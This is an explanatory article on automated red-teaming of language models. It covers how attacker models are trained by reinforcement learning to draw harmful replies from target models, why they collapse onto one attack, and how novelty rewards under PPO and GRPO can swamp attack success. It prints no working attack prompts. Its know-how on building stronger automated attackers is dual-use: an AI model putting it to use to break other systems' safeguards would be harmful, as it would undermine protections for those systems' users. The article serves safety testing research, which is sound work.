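# When novelty rewards overwhelm attack success in automated red-teaming of language models

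## Automated red-teaming and why novelty is rewarded

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before its users do. For a language model, the attack is a prompt, and the failure is a response the developer does not want, such as an insult or someone's private data. Human testers can write these prompts, but this is slow and costs money. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write the prompts, and later work on trained attackers builds on this method.

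Automated red-teaming uses three models. The *attacker model* writes prompts to test the *target model*, which answers them. The *judge*, a classifier or another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts whose answers the judge labels harmful. Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot running on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher as the attacker, and their judge was a much smaller Gopher model that they had trained to recognise offensive text.

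An attacker can find failures without any training. Given a one-line instruction to list questions, Gopher wrote half a million, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raises that rate. In each step, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, and the judge scores each answer, say 0.9 for one that is almost certainly offensive and 0.02 for a polite one. Using only these scores, with no explanation of why a prompt worked, the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights slightly so that prompts that scored better than expected become more probable and the others less probable. The adjusted attacker then writes the next batch.

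### The success-only objective

Perez and colleagues trained the attacker to maximise the judge's expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write this objective in a form that has become convenient:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

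Here π is the attacker, y is the target's response to a prompt x that the attacker wrote, and R(y) is the judge's score. The reference π_ref is a language model without red-team training by reinforcement learning, usually the attacker's own starting point, and β sets the weight of the penalty. (Perez and colleagues themselves weight the penalty by α and the reinforcement-learning loss by 1 − α. Up to an overall scale that is the same thing, with β equal to α/(1 − α).)

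The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each prompt the attacker writes, the calculation takes the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the prompt is under the attacker than under the reference, then averages the results over all the attacker's prompts. The penalty is zero for an unchanged attacker and about 6.9 for one that has become a thousand times more likely to write each of its prompts. It keeps the prompts close to natural language, and Perez and colleagues added it to stop the attacker from settling on one high-scoring question.

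Neither term depends on what the attacker has already written, so the judge scores the thousandth copy of a successful prompt as highly as the first.

### Two measures of diversity

*Diversity* is how much the prompts in a set differ from one another. It is usually measured by how much their wording overlaps and how far apart they are in meaning.

SelfBLEU measures how much the prompts in a set overlap in wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short runs of words (n-grams) a sentence shares with reference sentences, and it uses the other prompts in the set as the references. For example, "What is your favourite film?" contains four two-word runs, and three of them also appear in "What is your favourite song?", an overlap of 75%. None of them appear in "Which movie do you like best?", so that overlap is zero. The full score combines runs of several lengths,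 and a higher SelfBLEU means a less diverse set.

The zero in that example is misleading because the film question and the movie question mean the same thing. Embedding distance is meant to capture this similarity. A sentence-embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose, with invented two-number vectors, that the film question is (0.8, 0.6), the movie question is (0.6, 0.8) and the song question is (1, 0). The film and movie questions are then 0.04 apart, and the film and song questions are 0.2 apart. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and also reflect things other than meaning, such as prompt length.

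### Mode collapse

Perez and colleagues ran their attacker at three strengths of the KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, the attacker succeeded more often and its questions became more similar to each other.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | SelfBLEU | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
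| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

In the last row, 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker kept rephrasing one hypothetical scenario that worked. This is *mode collapse*, the attacker's convergence on one prompt or a few near-identical ones. The α = 0.4 attacker had about the same success rate and diversity as paid human adversaries (the humans' questions drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time, at a SelfBLEU of 48.5). So a strong penalty increases variety but cuts the success rate by two thirds. Hong and colleagues found the same tradeoff with a far smaller attacker and target, both versions of GPT-2, where no value of β produced both success and diversity.

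Why should several equally good prompts not survive side by side? Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an answer that applies to reinforcement learning in general. They study an idealised learner that picks one of several outcomes, and they show that the odds between outcomes i and j change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

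where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the learner's current average. The important feature is that each advantage comes multiplied by a probability. Suppose prompts A and B both always succeed and everything else fails, and the attacker currently writes A 30% of the time and B 10%. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.6. But A's push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A pulls ahead although it is no better than B, and being ahead, it pulls ahead faster. A small accident at the start is enough to decide which attack wins.

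Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward inherently leads to collapse, and that a KL penalty only works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised objective has a unique optimum, where each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(V/β), with V being its expected reward. Every output therefore keeps some probability, so the optimal attacker cannot collapse onto a single prompt. The two results can be reconciled because that probability can be very small. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and have expected judge scores of 0.9 and 0.3. At β = 0.4 the optimal attacker writes the better one about 4.5 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 400, and a tester who samples a few hundred prompts may never see the weaker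 one. Equally good prompts would keep the relative odds they had under the reference model at this optimum, but a real training run takes finite steps based on small samples and may not reach it.

A collapsed attacker is enough for a tester who only needs to know whether the target can be broken, because one reliable attack shows that it can. But testers usually want *coverage*, which means finding as many of the different ways the target fails as possible. An attacker that succeeds 42% of the time with variations on one question has found roughly one fault. When the developer fixes it, the success rate drops, but the faults that the attacker stopped looking for remain. Coverage also matters to developers who use the attacks as training data. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that safety tuning on more diverse red-teaming prompts produced safer models.

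### Evidence from 2026 on attackers trained for success alone

The problem Perez and colleagues found also occurs with newer models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) alternated between training the attacker and the target, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common form of reinforcement learning. They found that the attacker's diversity tended to collapse, and that two recent techniques for countering this did not solve the problem.

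Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce that finding with open models of modest size, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the attacker and Phi-4-mini-instruct as the target. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A classifier marked each attack 1 for success or 0 for failure, and this mark was the only reward. GRPO subtracts the mean of the group of 16 from each mark and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. After every two updates of the attacker, the target was trained for one round to refuse the attacks that had worked.

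Tava measures attack diversity retention, which is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means no spread has been lost. After 24 attacker updates, retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of held-out requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from almost nothing to 85%, 58% and 77%. The attacks had narrowed but not yet collapsed completely, since only 13% to 21% were near-duplicates at the end. Part of the narrowing comes from the attacks growing longer, and retention is about 0.7 when only attacks of similar length are compared. Tava decided when to stop the runs after seeing interim results, which makes the reported intervals somewhat optimistic.

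Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then asked where in the loop the narrowing begins. One possible cause was the target's training. If the target keeps learning to refuse old attacks, perhaps only a narrow set still works. So Tava reran the co-trained set-up alongside two variants, one with a frozen target and one with the attacker's learning rate halved.

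| Run | Retention, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 50% | 0.552 | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 61% | 0.519 | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 16% | 0.705 | 53% |

Freezing the target did not protect diversity. By iteration twelve, the attacker with the frozen target had lost half its spread, while the attacker with the co-trained target had lost a tenth. By iteration 24, the two had nearly the same spread. A target that learns seems to delay the narrowing by giving the attacker something new to solve. However, the gap at iteration twelve may be overstated, because each row is a single run and the first two runs already differed by 0.16 at iteration two, when their set-ups were still identical. The co-trained run's 0.891 at iteration twelve is also high compared with the three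 earlier co-trained runs, which were at 0.70 to 0.76. Much of the apparent benefit of halving the learning rate at that point came from the attacker having learned very little. When Tava compared the runs at equal success, between 40% and 50%, the run with the halved learning rate had kept less diversity than the co-trained run (0.75 against 0.93).

According to Tava, the narrowing starts between the judge's score and the attacker's next batch. At every one of the 72 updates in the earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks in general were. New attacks that resembled a previous success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. A modest advantage like this was enough for one type of attack to come to dominate. In the co-trained run, one four-word opening grew from at most 16% of the training attacks around iterations seven to eleven to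 more than 83% at the end. Late in training, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and attacks without it 52%. Any tester would consider a 52% success rate good, yet training had almost eliminated the attacks without that opening.

GRPO's arithmetic is consistent with this. Once 12 of 16 attacks succeed, a success receives an advantage of only +0.58 and a failure receives −1.73, so an approach that fails slightly more often than the rest of its group has a negative average advantage, even if it usually succeeds. Tava's records show the same sequence. The common opening had a positive average advantage at first, and the alternatives had a negative one later. Tava does not claim to have proved the cause. The study did not measure whether an update makes a given successful attack more probable, and it did not test a different reward. It also leaves open whether the favoured attacks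 exploit the target or only get high scores from the judge.

In the co-trained and frozen runs, the embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell by about half, but the overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed. A tester who measured only n-gram overlap would therefore have missed the narrowing. The attacks shared hardly any three-word sequences to begin with, and their wording stayed different as their substance converged.

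### Asking for variety, and getting only variety

If the narrowing starts with the reward, the obvious fix is to change the reward. The designer can add a *novelty reward* to the *success term*, the part that depends on the judge. The novelty reward is higher the less a prompt resembles earlier ones, so repeating an old success earns less than finding a new one. In curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT), Hong and colleagues use two novelty rewards, one based on SelfBLEU and one on embeddings, and add a bonus for randomness.

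The other approach stores attacks in an *archive*, often a grid with one cell for each type of attack. A new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell, so a strong attack of one type cannot replace a weaker attack of another. This is a form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for a set of solutions that are each good and differ from one another.

When the novelty reward is added to the score, a prompt can earn it even if the target gives a harmless answer. New harmless questions are much easier to write than new attacks, so training can favor novelty over attack success. Hong and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, because novelty will dominate the objective unless its weight is tuned. *Novelty dominance* is the state in which training raises novelty while attack success stays near zero or falls.

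When novelty rewards overwhelm attack success, the result is easy to distinguish from mode collapse, in which the attacks work but are all alike. It is harder to distinguish from an attacker that was never any good, which can also produce varied prompts that fail. Gopher was such an attacker before any training, when its questions were most diverse and its success rate was 3.7%. Hong and colleagues found another in a run against GPT2-alpaca, a small instruction-following target. Their attacker, trained on success alone, wrote prompts that were far apart in embedding space and seldom drew a clearly toxic response. High diversity and low success at the end of a run are therefore not enough for the diagnosis. Novelty must also have risen during training while success did not. Attributing the failure to the novelty reward also requires a second run of the same attacker against the same target,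 with the novelty weight set to zero, in which the attacker does learn to succeed.

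## What the reward formula predicts

Training pushes an attacker towards whatever earns more reward, so we can use the reward formula to predict when varied but harmless prompts will earn more than a working attack. The worked examples here use invented numbers to show why a novelty weight that works on one target can fail on another.

### The CRT objective

In curiosity-driven red-teaming, Hong and colleagues train the attacker to maximise

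$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x|z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|z)} - \lambda_E\log\pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\right]$$

where z is a cue for the attacker (for example, three sample instructions and an empty fourth line), x is the prompt it writes and y is the target's response. R(y) is the success term. After it comes the KL penalty from the success-only objective, written here for a single prompt, and then the entropy bonus. The sum at the end contains the novelty rewards, each with its own weight.

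The entropy bonus is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, so it favours an attacker that spreads its probability over many prompts. At Hong and colleagues' weight of 0.01, a prompt with a probability of one in a thousand receives a bonus of 0.069, and one with a probability of one in a million receives 0.138. The bonus depends only on the attacker's current probabilities, so the same prompt can receive it repeatedly.

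The novelty rewards do depend on the past. They compare the new prompt with the history 𝒳, which contains every prompt the attacker has written so far in training:

$$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=2}^{5}\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x,n)$$

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

Here n is the length of the word runs, and φ is the sentence-embedding model. Hong and colleagues write both formulas as sums, but they also say that the rewards have the same range as the judge's score, which can only be true of averages. *DiveR-CT* writes them as averages. Both rewards are negative similarities, so they are near zero for a prompt unlike any earlier one. The examples add 1 to each reward, which defines novelty as 1 minus the average similarity and doesn't change how prompts compare.

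Hong and colleagues give each novelty reward a weight of 1.0 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.001. The penalty subtracts only 0.007 from the reward for a prompt that is a thousand times more probable under the attacker than under the reference model. The entropy bonus weakens the penalty further. At the formula's optimum, if two prompts earn the same reward and one is a thousand times more probable under the reference model, the attacker generates that one only about 1.9 times as often as the other. The formula therefore does little to keep the prompts close to natural language. In their instruction-following experiments, Hong and colleagues add a penalty equal to a classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish.

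Only R(y) depends on the target's answer, so fluent, harmless prompts can earn everything else.

### When harmless variety earns more

Suppose the attacker has two options. It can repeat an attack that works with probability p and has a novelty of 0.1, or it can write varied harmless prompts that never work and have a novelty of 0.9. With a single novelty reward of weight λ, and the small terms left out, the attack earns p + 0.1λ and harmless variety earns 0.9λ. Harmless variety therefore earns more once

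$$\lambda > \frac{p}{0.8}$$

The threshold is 1.125 for a weak target, where the attack works 90% of the time, and 0.125 for a robust one, where it works 10% of the time. At λ = 1, the attack scores slightly higher than the alternative on the weak target (1.0 to 0.9) and much lower on the robust one (0.2 to 0.9). *DiveR-CT* reports a drop of this kind. At its default weights, CRT had much less attack success against Llama-2-7b-chat or Llama-3-8B-Instruct than against a small GPT-2 model.

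In general, the threshold is the success the attacker gives up divided by the novelty it gains. Hong and colleagues suggest that a weight of 1.0 works best because the novelty rewards and the judge's score have the same range. The example shows that this is not enough, because both can still run from 0 to 1 on the robust target, but the attacker can reach only the bottom tenth of the judge's range.

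The threshold also changes during training and is usually lowest at the start. The untrained Gopher attacker succeeded 3.7% of the time, which would put the threshold at 0.046 in this example. Novelty may still be useful at this stage, because an attacker that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from the success term and may find its first working attack by trying varied prompts. Whether the early push towards variety helps or does damage depends on how soon it leads to a success.

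The example leaves out the varied, successful prompts that CRT is meant to produce. If these have a novelty of 0.9 and any success probability q above zero, they earn q + 0.9λ, which is more than harmless varied prompts earn at any weight. So when equally novel attacks exist, harmless prompts never earn the highest reward, and an attacker that settles on them has failed to find something better. But working attacks may share features that limit their novelty. If the most novel working attack reaches only 0.5, the thresholds become 2.25 on the weak target and 0.25 on the robust one, and harmless varied prompts earn the highest reward at weights above them.

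Fixed novelty values also make the switch look too abrupt, since a prompt becomes less novel the more often the attacker writes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, solve a version in which each response earns its own quality plus λ times the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it. Suppose the attacker has one attack, which works with probability p, and an endless supply of different harmless prompts. If it writes the attack a fraction a of the time, its expected reward is

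$$pa + \lambda(1 - a^2)$$

because two prompts can only be identical if both are the attack. This is highest at a = p/(2λ), or at a = 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. With λ = 1, an attack that works 90% of the time makes up 45% of the prompts, for an overall attack success rate of 40.5%. An attack that works 10% of the time makes up only 5% of the prompts, for an overall rate of 0.5%. The attack has become nine times less reliable, but the overall success rate has fallen 81-fold, because the attacker also uses the attack nine times less often.

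### When every attempt fails

Many attackers trained in 2026 use GRPO, where a small novelty weight may offer no protection at all. For example, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains a Qwen3-8B attacker with GRPO and a diversity term. GRPO gives prompt i in a group the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

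Suppose the attacker writes five prompts that all fail, with novelties from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The success term is zero, so each reward is λ times the prompt's novelty. The rewards have a mean of 0.5λ and a standard deviation of 0.141λ, so λ cancels when we subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation.

| Novelty | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Advantage at either weight |
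|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | −1.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.004 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.006 | +0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.007 | +1.41 |

For comparison, a single success in a group of five prompts gets an advantage of +2.00 if novelty plays no part. The most novel failure in a group with no successes therefore gets an advantage about 70% as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier when the rewards in a group barely differ.

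If some but not all of the five prompts succeed, the weight works as intended. With one success and λ = 0.01, the successful prompt gets an advantage of about +2.00, and differences in novelty move the failures' advantages by less than 0.01. When all five succeed, the weight cancels out again, but the most novel working attack then gets the highest advantage, which is what a tester wants. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives the same effect for mathematics training. Its bonus could change a reward by at most 0.05, yet the bonus's weight approximately cancelled out in groups where all the answers agreed.

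How much this matters depends on how often every attempt in a group fails. If attempts succeed independently 10% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 contain no success. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups contain none. The novelty weight therefore has no effect in many more groups when the target is robust.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves the cancellation for groups that fail and tests it on language-model agents doing household tasks simulated in text. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next. Agents trained with a bonus weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 ended with success rates of 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without the bonus. The largest advantages in the failed groups were nearly the same at the two ends of that tenfold range, about 7.2 and 7.3. When Wang removed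 only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate recovered to 51.6%.

The algebra does not depend on what the bonus measures, so it still applies to novelty rewards, even though these agents were not red-teaming and their bonus rewarded predictability, which is almost the opposite of novelty. One of Wang's controls suggests that novelty could be a risky case, because an attacker can easily influence its own novelty. In that control, a random bonus with similar variance, which the agent could not influence, cut success to 23.4% rather than to zero. Most of Wang's comparisons use single runs.

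### Exceptions to the cancellation

Some variants of GRPO avoid the problem by changing the division by σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between three common variants to how they handle σ. Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the weight keeps its effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the division exaggerates the advantages in nearly unanimous groups. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before weighting and adding them, so the weights also keep their effect. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt fails. With a novelty reward, that filter has to check the success marks, because the combined rewards in a failed group are no longer equal.

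| Method | Advantage of the most novel of the five failures, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.41 |
| Separate normalisation, weight applied afterwards | +0.014 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.002 |
| GRPO without failed groups | no update |

In Wang's runs, discarding the failed groups raised success only to 39.6%, and a version with separate normalisation reached 31.2%. Both prevented the total collapse but did worse than training without a bonus. Dr. GRPO may also protect less than the table suggests, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale updates. If almost every group fails for a long time, even very small advantages can produce steps of normal size.

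The constant ε also breaks the cancellation, but only when the weight λ is extremely small. Wang's software sets ε to one millionth, so in the five-prompt example λ would have to fall to about 0.000007 before ε halved the advantages.

The cancellation also requires novelty to be the main difference within the group. If the reward includes a gibberish penalty that varies by 0.05 from prompt to prompt, a novelty weight of 0.01 has little influence, because the penalty accounts for most of the standard deviation. A judge that gives graded scores can have a similar effect. If it scores two failures 0.02 and 0.08, the success term still affects the update, although such small differences may be noise in the judge. Hong and colleagues trained with PPO, an older algorithm that compares a reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so the example doesn't describe their runs.

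Some novelty rewards compare a prompt only with others in its group, not with a history. In a group of two, such a reward gives both prompts the same bonus, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so neither gains an advantage. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives this kind of bonus only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight in a group of K, which is one third for K = 4, three sevenths for K = 8, and always less than one half. This makes novelty less likely to dominate in groups with some successes. But if every attempt in a group of three or more fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels both this fraction and λ, which restores the advantage from novelty to full size.

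### Why the novelty reward need not fade

In a small maze, a novelty bonus shrinks toward zero as the agent revisits cells. For example, a maze might have 100 cells, with a bonus equal to one divided by the square root of the number of visits to a cell. After 10,000 steps spread evenly over the maze, each cell has had 100 visits and the bonus is 0.1. After a million steps, the bonus is 0.01, and the reward for reaching the exit determines what the agent does.

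The attacker can always find another harmless prompt that it has not yet written. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word strings. Even if only one in 10¹⁵ makes sense, that leaves 10¹⁵ sensible prompts. The main training runs in *DiveR-CT* produced 512,000 prompts, enough to cover about one in two billion of them.

Measuring similarity restores some of the fading because common word pairs soon appear in the history, but this also makes odd wording more valuable. The sample CRT prompts in *DiveR-CT* include long chains of hyphenated words, which are an easy way to produce word sequences not yet in the history. *DiveR-CT* does not test whether the novelty reward caused these chains.

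A designer could make the bonus fade by lowering its weight, λ, during training, but with GRPO this may come too late. In one run, Wang lowered the weight gradually to zero, but attack success began to collapse while the weight was still about 0.068 and did not recover by the end. In another run, the weight reached zero early, before the decline began, and the agent finished with an attack success rate of 40.1%.

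### Why average similarity stops being useful

Another weakness of CRT's embedding reward is that it uses the average similarity to the whole history, and a new prompt barely changes an average over many thousands of others. An appendix to *DiveR-CT* shows that if the attacker follows one prompt with a near-copy, the embedding reward changes by no more than about 2/(t + 1), where t is the number of prompts in the history.

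Suppose ordinary prompts have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, and the attacker finds an outlier with a similarity of 0.1 to all of them. The outlier's novelty is 0.9. After 100 copies of it are added to a history of 1,000 ordinary prompts, its novelty is 0.82. If the history contains 100,000 ordinary prompts instead, 100 copies lower its novelty only to 0.899, and the attacker would have to write about 22,000 copies before an ordinary prompt became equally novel.

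The reason is geometric. The average cosine similarity between a prompt and the history equals the dot product of the prompt's embedding, scaled to length one, and the mean of all the earlier embeddings, each also scaled to length one. The reward therefore compares each prompt only with that mean. It is highest for prompts whose embeddings point away from the mean, even if those prompts resemble one another. *DiveR-CT* found that the embeddings of CRT's prompts spread mainly in one direction, as this would predict.

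The SelfBLEU reward offers some protection because it counts matching word sequences anywhere in the history, so an exact copy loses its novelty at once. A paraphrase of the outlier can still score well on both measures. An attacker can therefore keep a high novelty reward while its prompts become more alike, and if the outlier is harmless, those prompts also fail as attacks. Testers therefore have to compare the prompts directly to know whether they are diverse. *DiveR-CT* replaces the overall average with the average over a prompt's nearest neighbours, so a few copies are enough to remove the reward.

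### Trade-offs a fixed weight cannot reach

So far the choice has been between repeating one attack and generating varied but harmless prompts. A tester might accept a compromise between the two, but when the reward is a weighted sum, sometimes no choice of weights gives that compromise the highest score.

On a chart with novelty on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical axis, the repeated attack is at the upper left (novelty 0.1, success 0.9) and harmless variety is at the lower right (novelty 0.9, success 0). An attacker with moderately varied prompts is between them (novelty 0.4, success 0.4). Choosing the weight λ is like setting the angle of a ruler on the chart, with a steeper downward slope for a larger λ. When the ruler slides in from the upper right, the first point it touches has the highest total reward. The moderate attacker lies below the straight line joining the other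 two points, so the ruler touches one of them first for any λ.

| Novelty weight λ | Repeated attack | Moderately varied attacks | Harmless variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1.125 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

As the weight λ passes 1.125, the best choice jumps from the repeated attack to the harmless prompts. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus smooth this jump, but only over a narrow range at CRT's weights. At the formula's optimum, the ratio goes from 100 to 1 in favour of the repeated attack at λ = 1.06 to 100 to 1 against it at λ = 1.19. This assumes that the two options are equally numerous. Harmless prompts are more numerous, which would move the range lower without widening it. If the moderate attacker had a novelty of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.7, it would lie above the line joining the two options on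 the chart, and it would be the best choice at any weight between 0.5 and 1.75.

An attacker that mixes strategies can beat the moderate attacker on both measures. If it repeats the attack half the time and writes harmless prompts the other half, it averages a success rate of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.5. But this mixture is much less useful to a tester, because its successes are all copies of one attack and its variety comes entirely from prompts that fail. The weighted sum doesn't reflect this because it adds the two averages without requiring the same prompt to be both novel and successful.

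A designer may want as much variety as possible while keeping success above, say, 40%. A fixed weight can achieve this only by luck or repeated tuning, and the right value changes with the target. *DiveR-CT* instead sets a required level of success. Hong and colleagues suggest EIPO, a training method that optimises success before novelty, as a possible fix.

This arithmetic doesn't show how often real training runs fail. That depends on how much novelty an attacker gains by giving up a working attack and how easily it finds a different one, and only experiments can measure either.

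## Experiments comparing novelty rewards with other training methods

According to the formula, a fixed novelty weight should work well when attacks on the target model often succeed and poorly when they seldom do. Most published comparisons fit this prediction, but few isolate the novelty reward as the cause. The target models date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most about eight billion parameters, so they are small and old by 2026 standards.

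### CRT on weak targets

In 2024, Hong and colleagues first tried CRT on a very easy target. The attacker was GPT-2 (137 million parameters), and the target was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. The attacker received the first four words of a review and added a few more, and the target continued the text. A hate-speech classifier scored the continuations. Each method generated about 100,000 prompts, and Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds.

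The most informative comparison was with the same attacker, trained with the same algorithm (PPO) on only the judge's score and the KL penalty. The two attackers had similar success rates on this target, but CRT's successful prompts were much more diverse in both wording and meaning.

Another competing method, by Casper and colleagues, rewarded the attacker when the target's responses differed from one another. This did little to make the prompts more diverse, because an attacker can keep repeating a prompt that draws many different answers.

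Hong and colleagues then tested two instruction-following targets, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, generating about 40,000 prompts with each method. This time CRT had a higher success rate than the success-only attacker, and its successes were more diverse. They suggest that working attacks were harder to find here, so searching more widely helped the attacker. The run against GPT2-alpaca supports this, since the success-only attacker seldom drew a clearly toxic response and so had little to reinforce. A novelty reward can therefore raise success, provided that variety soon leads to a working attack.

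Hong and colleagues measure diversity only among successful prompts, so varied prompts that fail don't raise an attacker's score. They draw 100 samples of 100 successful prompts and average the results. Their success rate covers every prompt the attacker writes during training, so a method that finds its first working attack late will have a low rate even if it performs well by the end.

To find out which addition mattered, the researchers also tested the reward terms separately on the film-review task. The entropy bonus slightly raised success and diversity of meaning, but not diversity of wording. The SelfBLEU reward raised both kinds of diversity, although it measures only wording. The attacker trained with all the terms had the most diverse successful attacks and about the same success rate as the other versions.

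Hong and colleagues raised the success-only attacker's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes its word choices more random. Its prompts became more diverse but remained less diverse than CRT's at 0.7. Hong and colleagues conclude that rewards based on earlier prompts widen coverage more than randomness does. However, attacks succeeded easily on this target, so these tests don't show which reward term would most reduce attack success on a harder one.

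### CRT on Llama-2-7b-chat

Hong and colleagues used the same reward weights in every experiment. They warn that the weight needed to stop novelty from dominating can depend on the model or the task, and one of their experiments may illustrate the problem.

Hong and colleagues ran CRT against Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic answers. The judge, this time a different toxicity classifier, scored the responses to 196 of CRT's prompts as toxic. They present this as a success because Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% for the model on a fixed set of test prompts. But if this run was as long as the others on instruction-following targets, CRT tried 40,000 prompts and only about 0.5% of them succeeded. Some of the 196 were also false alarms, in which the judge had misread a polite answer.

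This could be because novelty rewards overwhelmed attack success, or because the attacker was too weak for the target. A run that rewarded only attack success could distinguish between these explanations, but Hong and colleagues don't report one against Llama-2-7b-chat.

### PPO + Novelty on five targets

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their version of the same idea, PPO + Novelty, on a wider range of targets. These were GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b and three models with safety training (Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). A hate-speech classifier evaluated attacks on the first two. Llama-Guard, a language model that takes the prompt and response together as input, evaluated attacks on the other three.

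The attacker was again a small GPT-2, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned it to imitate 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets, according to an appendix to an earlier version of their paper. Every trained attacker started from that model, so it already wrote requests that sounded harmful.

The results on Gemma-2b-it differ most sharply:

| Attacker | How it learns | Attack success rate |
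|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | No training, five example prompts | 18.31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates the 3,003 harmful prompts | 3.94% |
| REINFORCE | Judge's score and KL penalty | 98.45% |
| PPO + Novelty | Judge's score, KL penalty, novelty rewards and entropy bonus | 0.00% |
| GFlowNet | Writes each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward | 11.57% |
| GFlowNet + MLE | Imitates the best prompts from GFlowNet training | 85.16% |

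REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO, reached a 98.45% success rate by writing almost the same prompt every time. PPO + Novelty found no prompts that worked. GFlowNet + MLE, which Lee and colleagues propose, was the only method to combine a high success rate with varied prompts.

PPO + Novelty failed in the same way on Llama-2-7b-chat. Its success rate was 0.00%, compared with 62.7% for GFlowNet + MLE, although the average cosine distance between its prompts was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.68. A response counted as harmful if the judge scored it above 0.5, and none of the 10,000 prompts that Lee and colleagues sampled from the trained attacker scored above 0.2.

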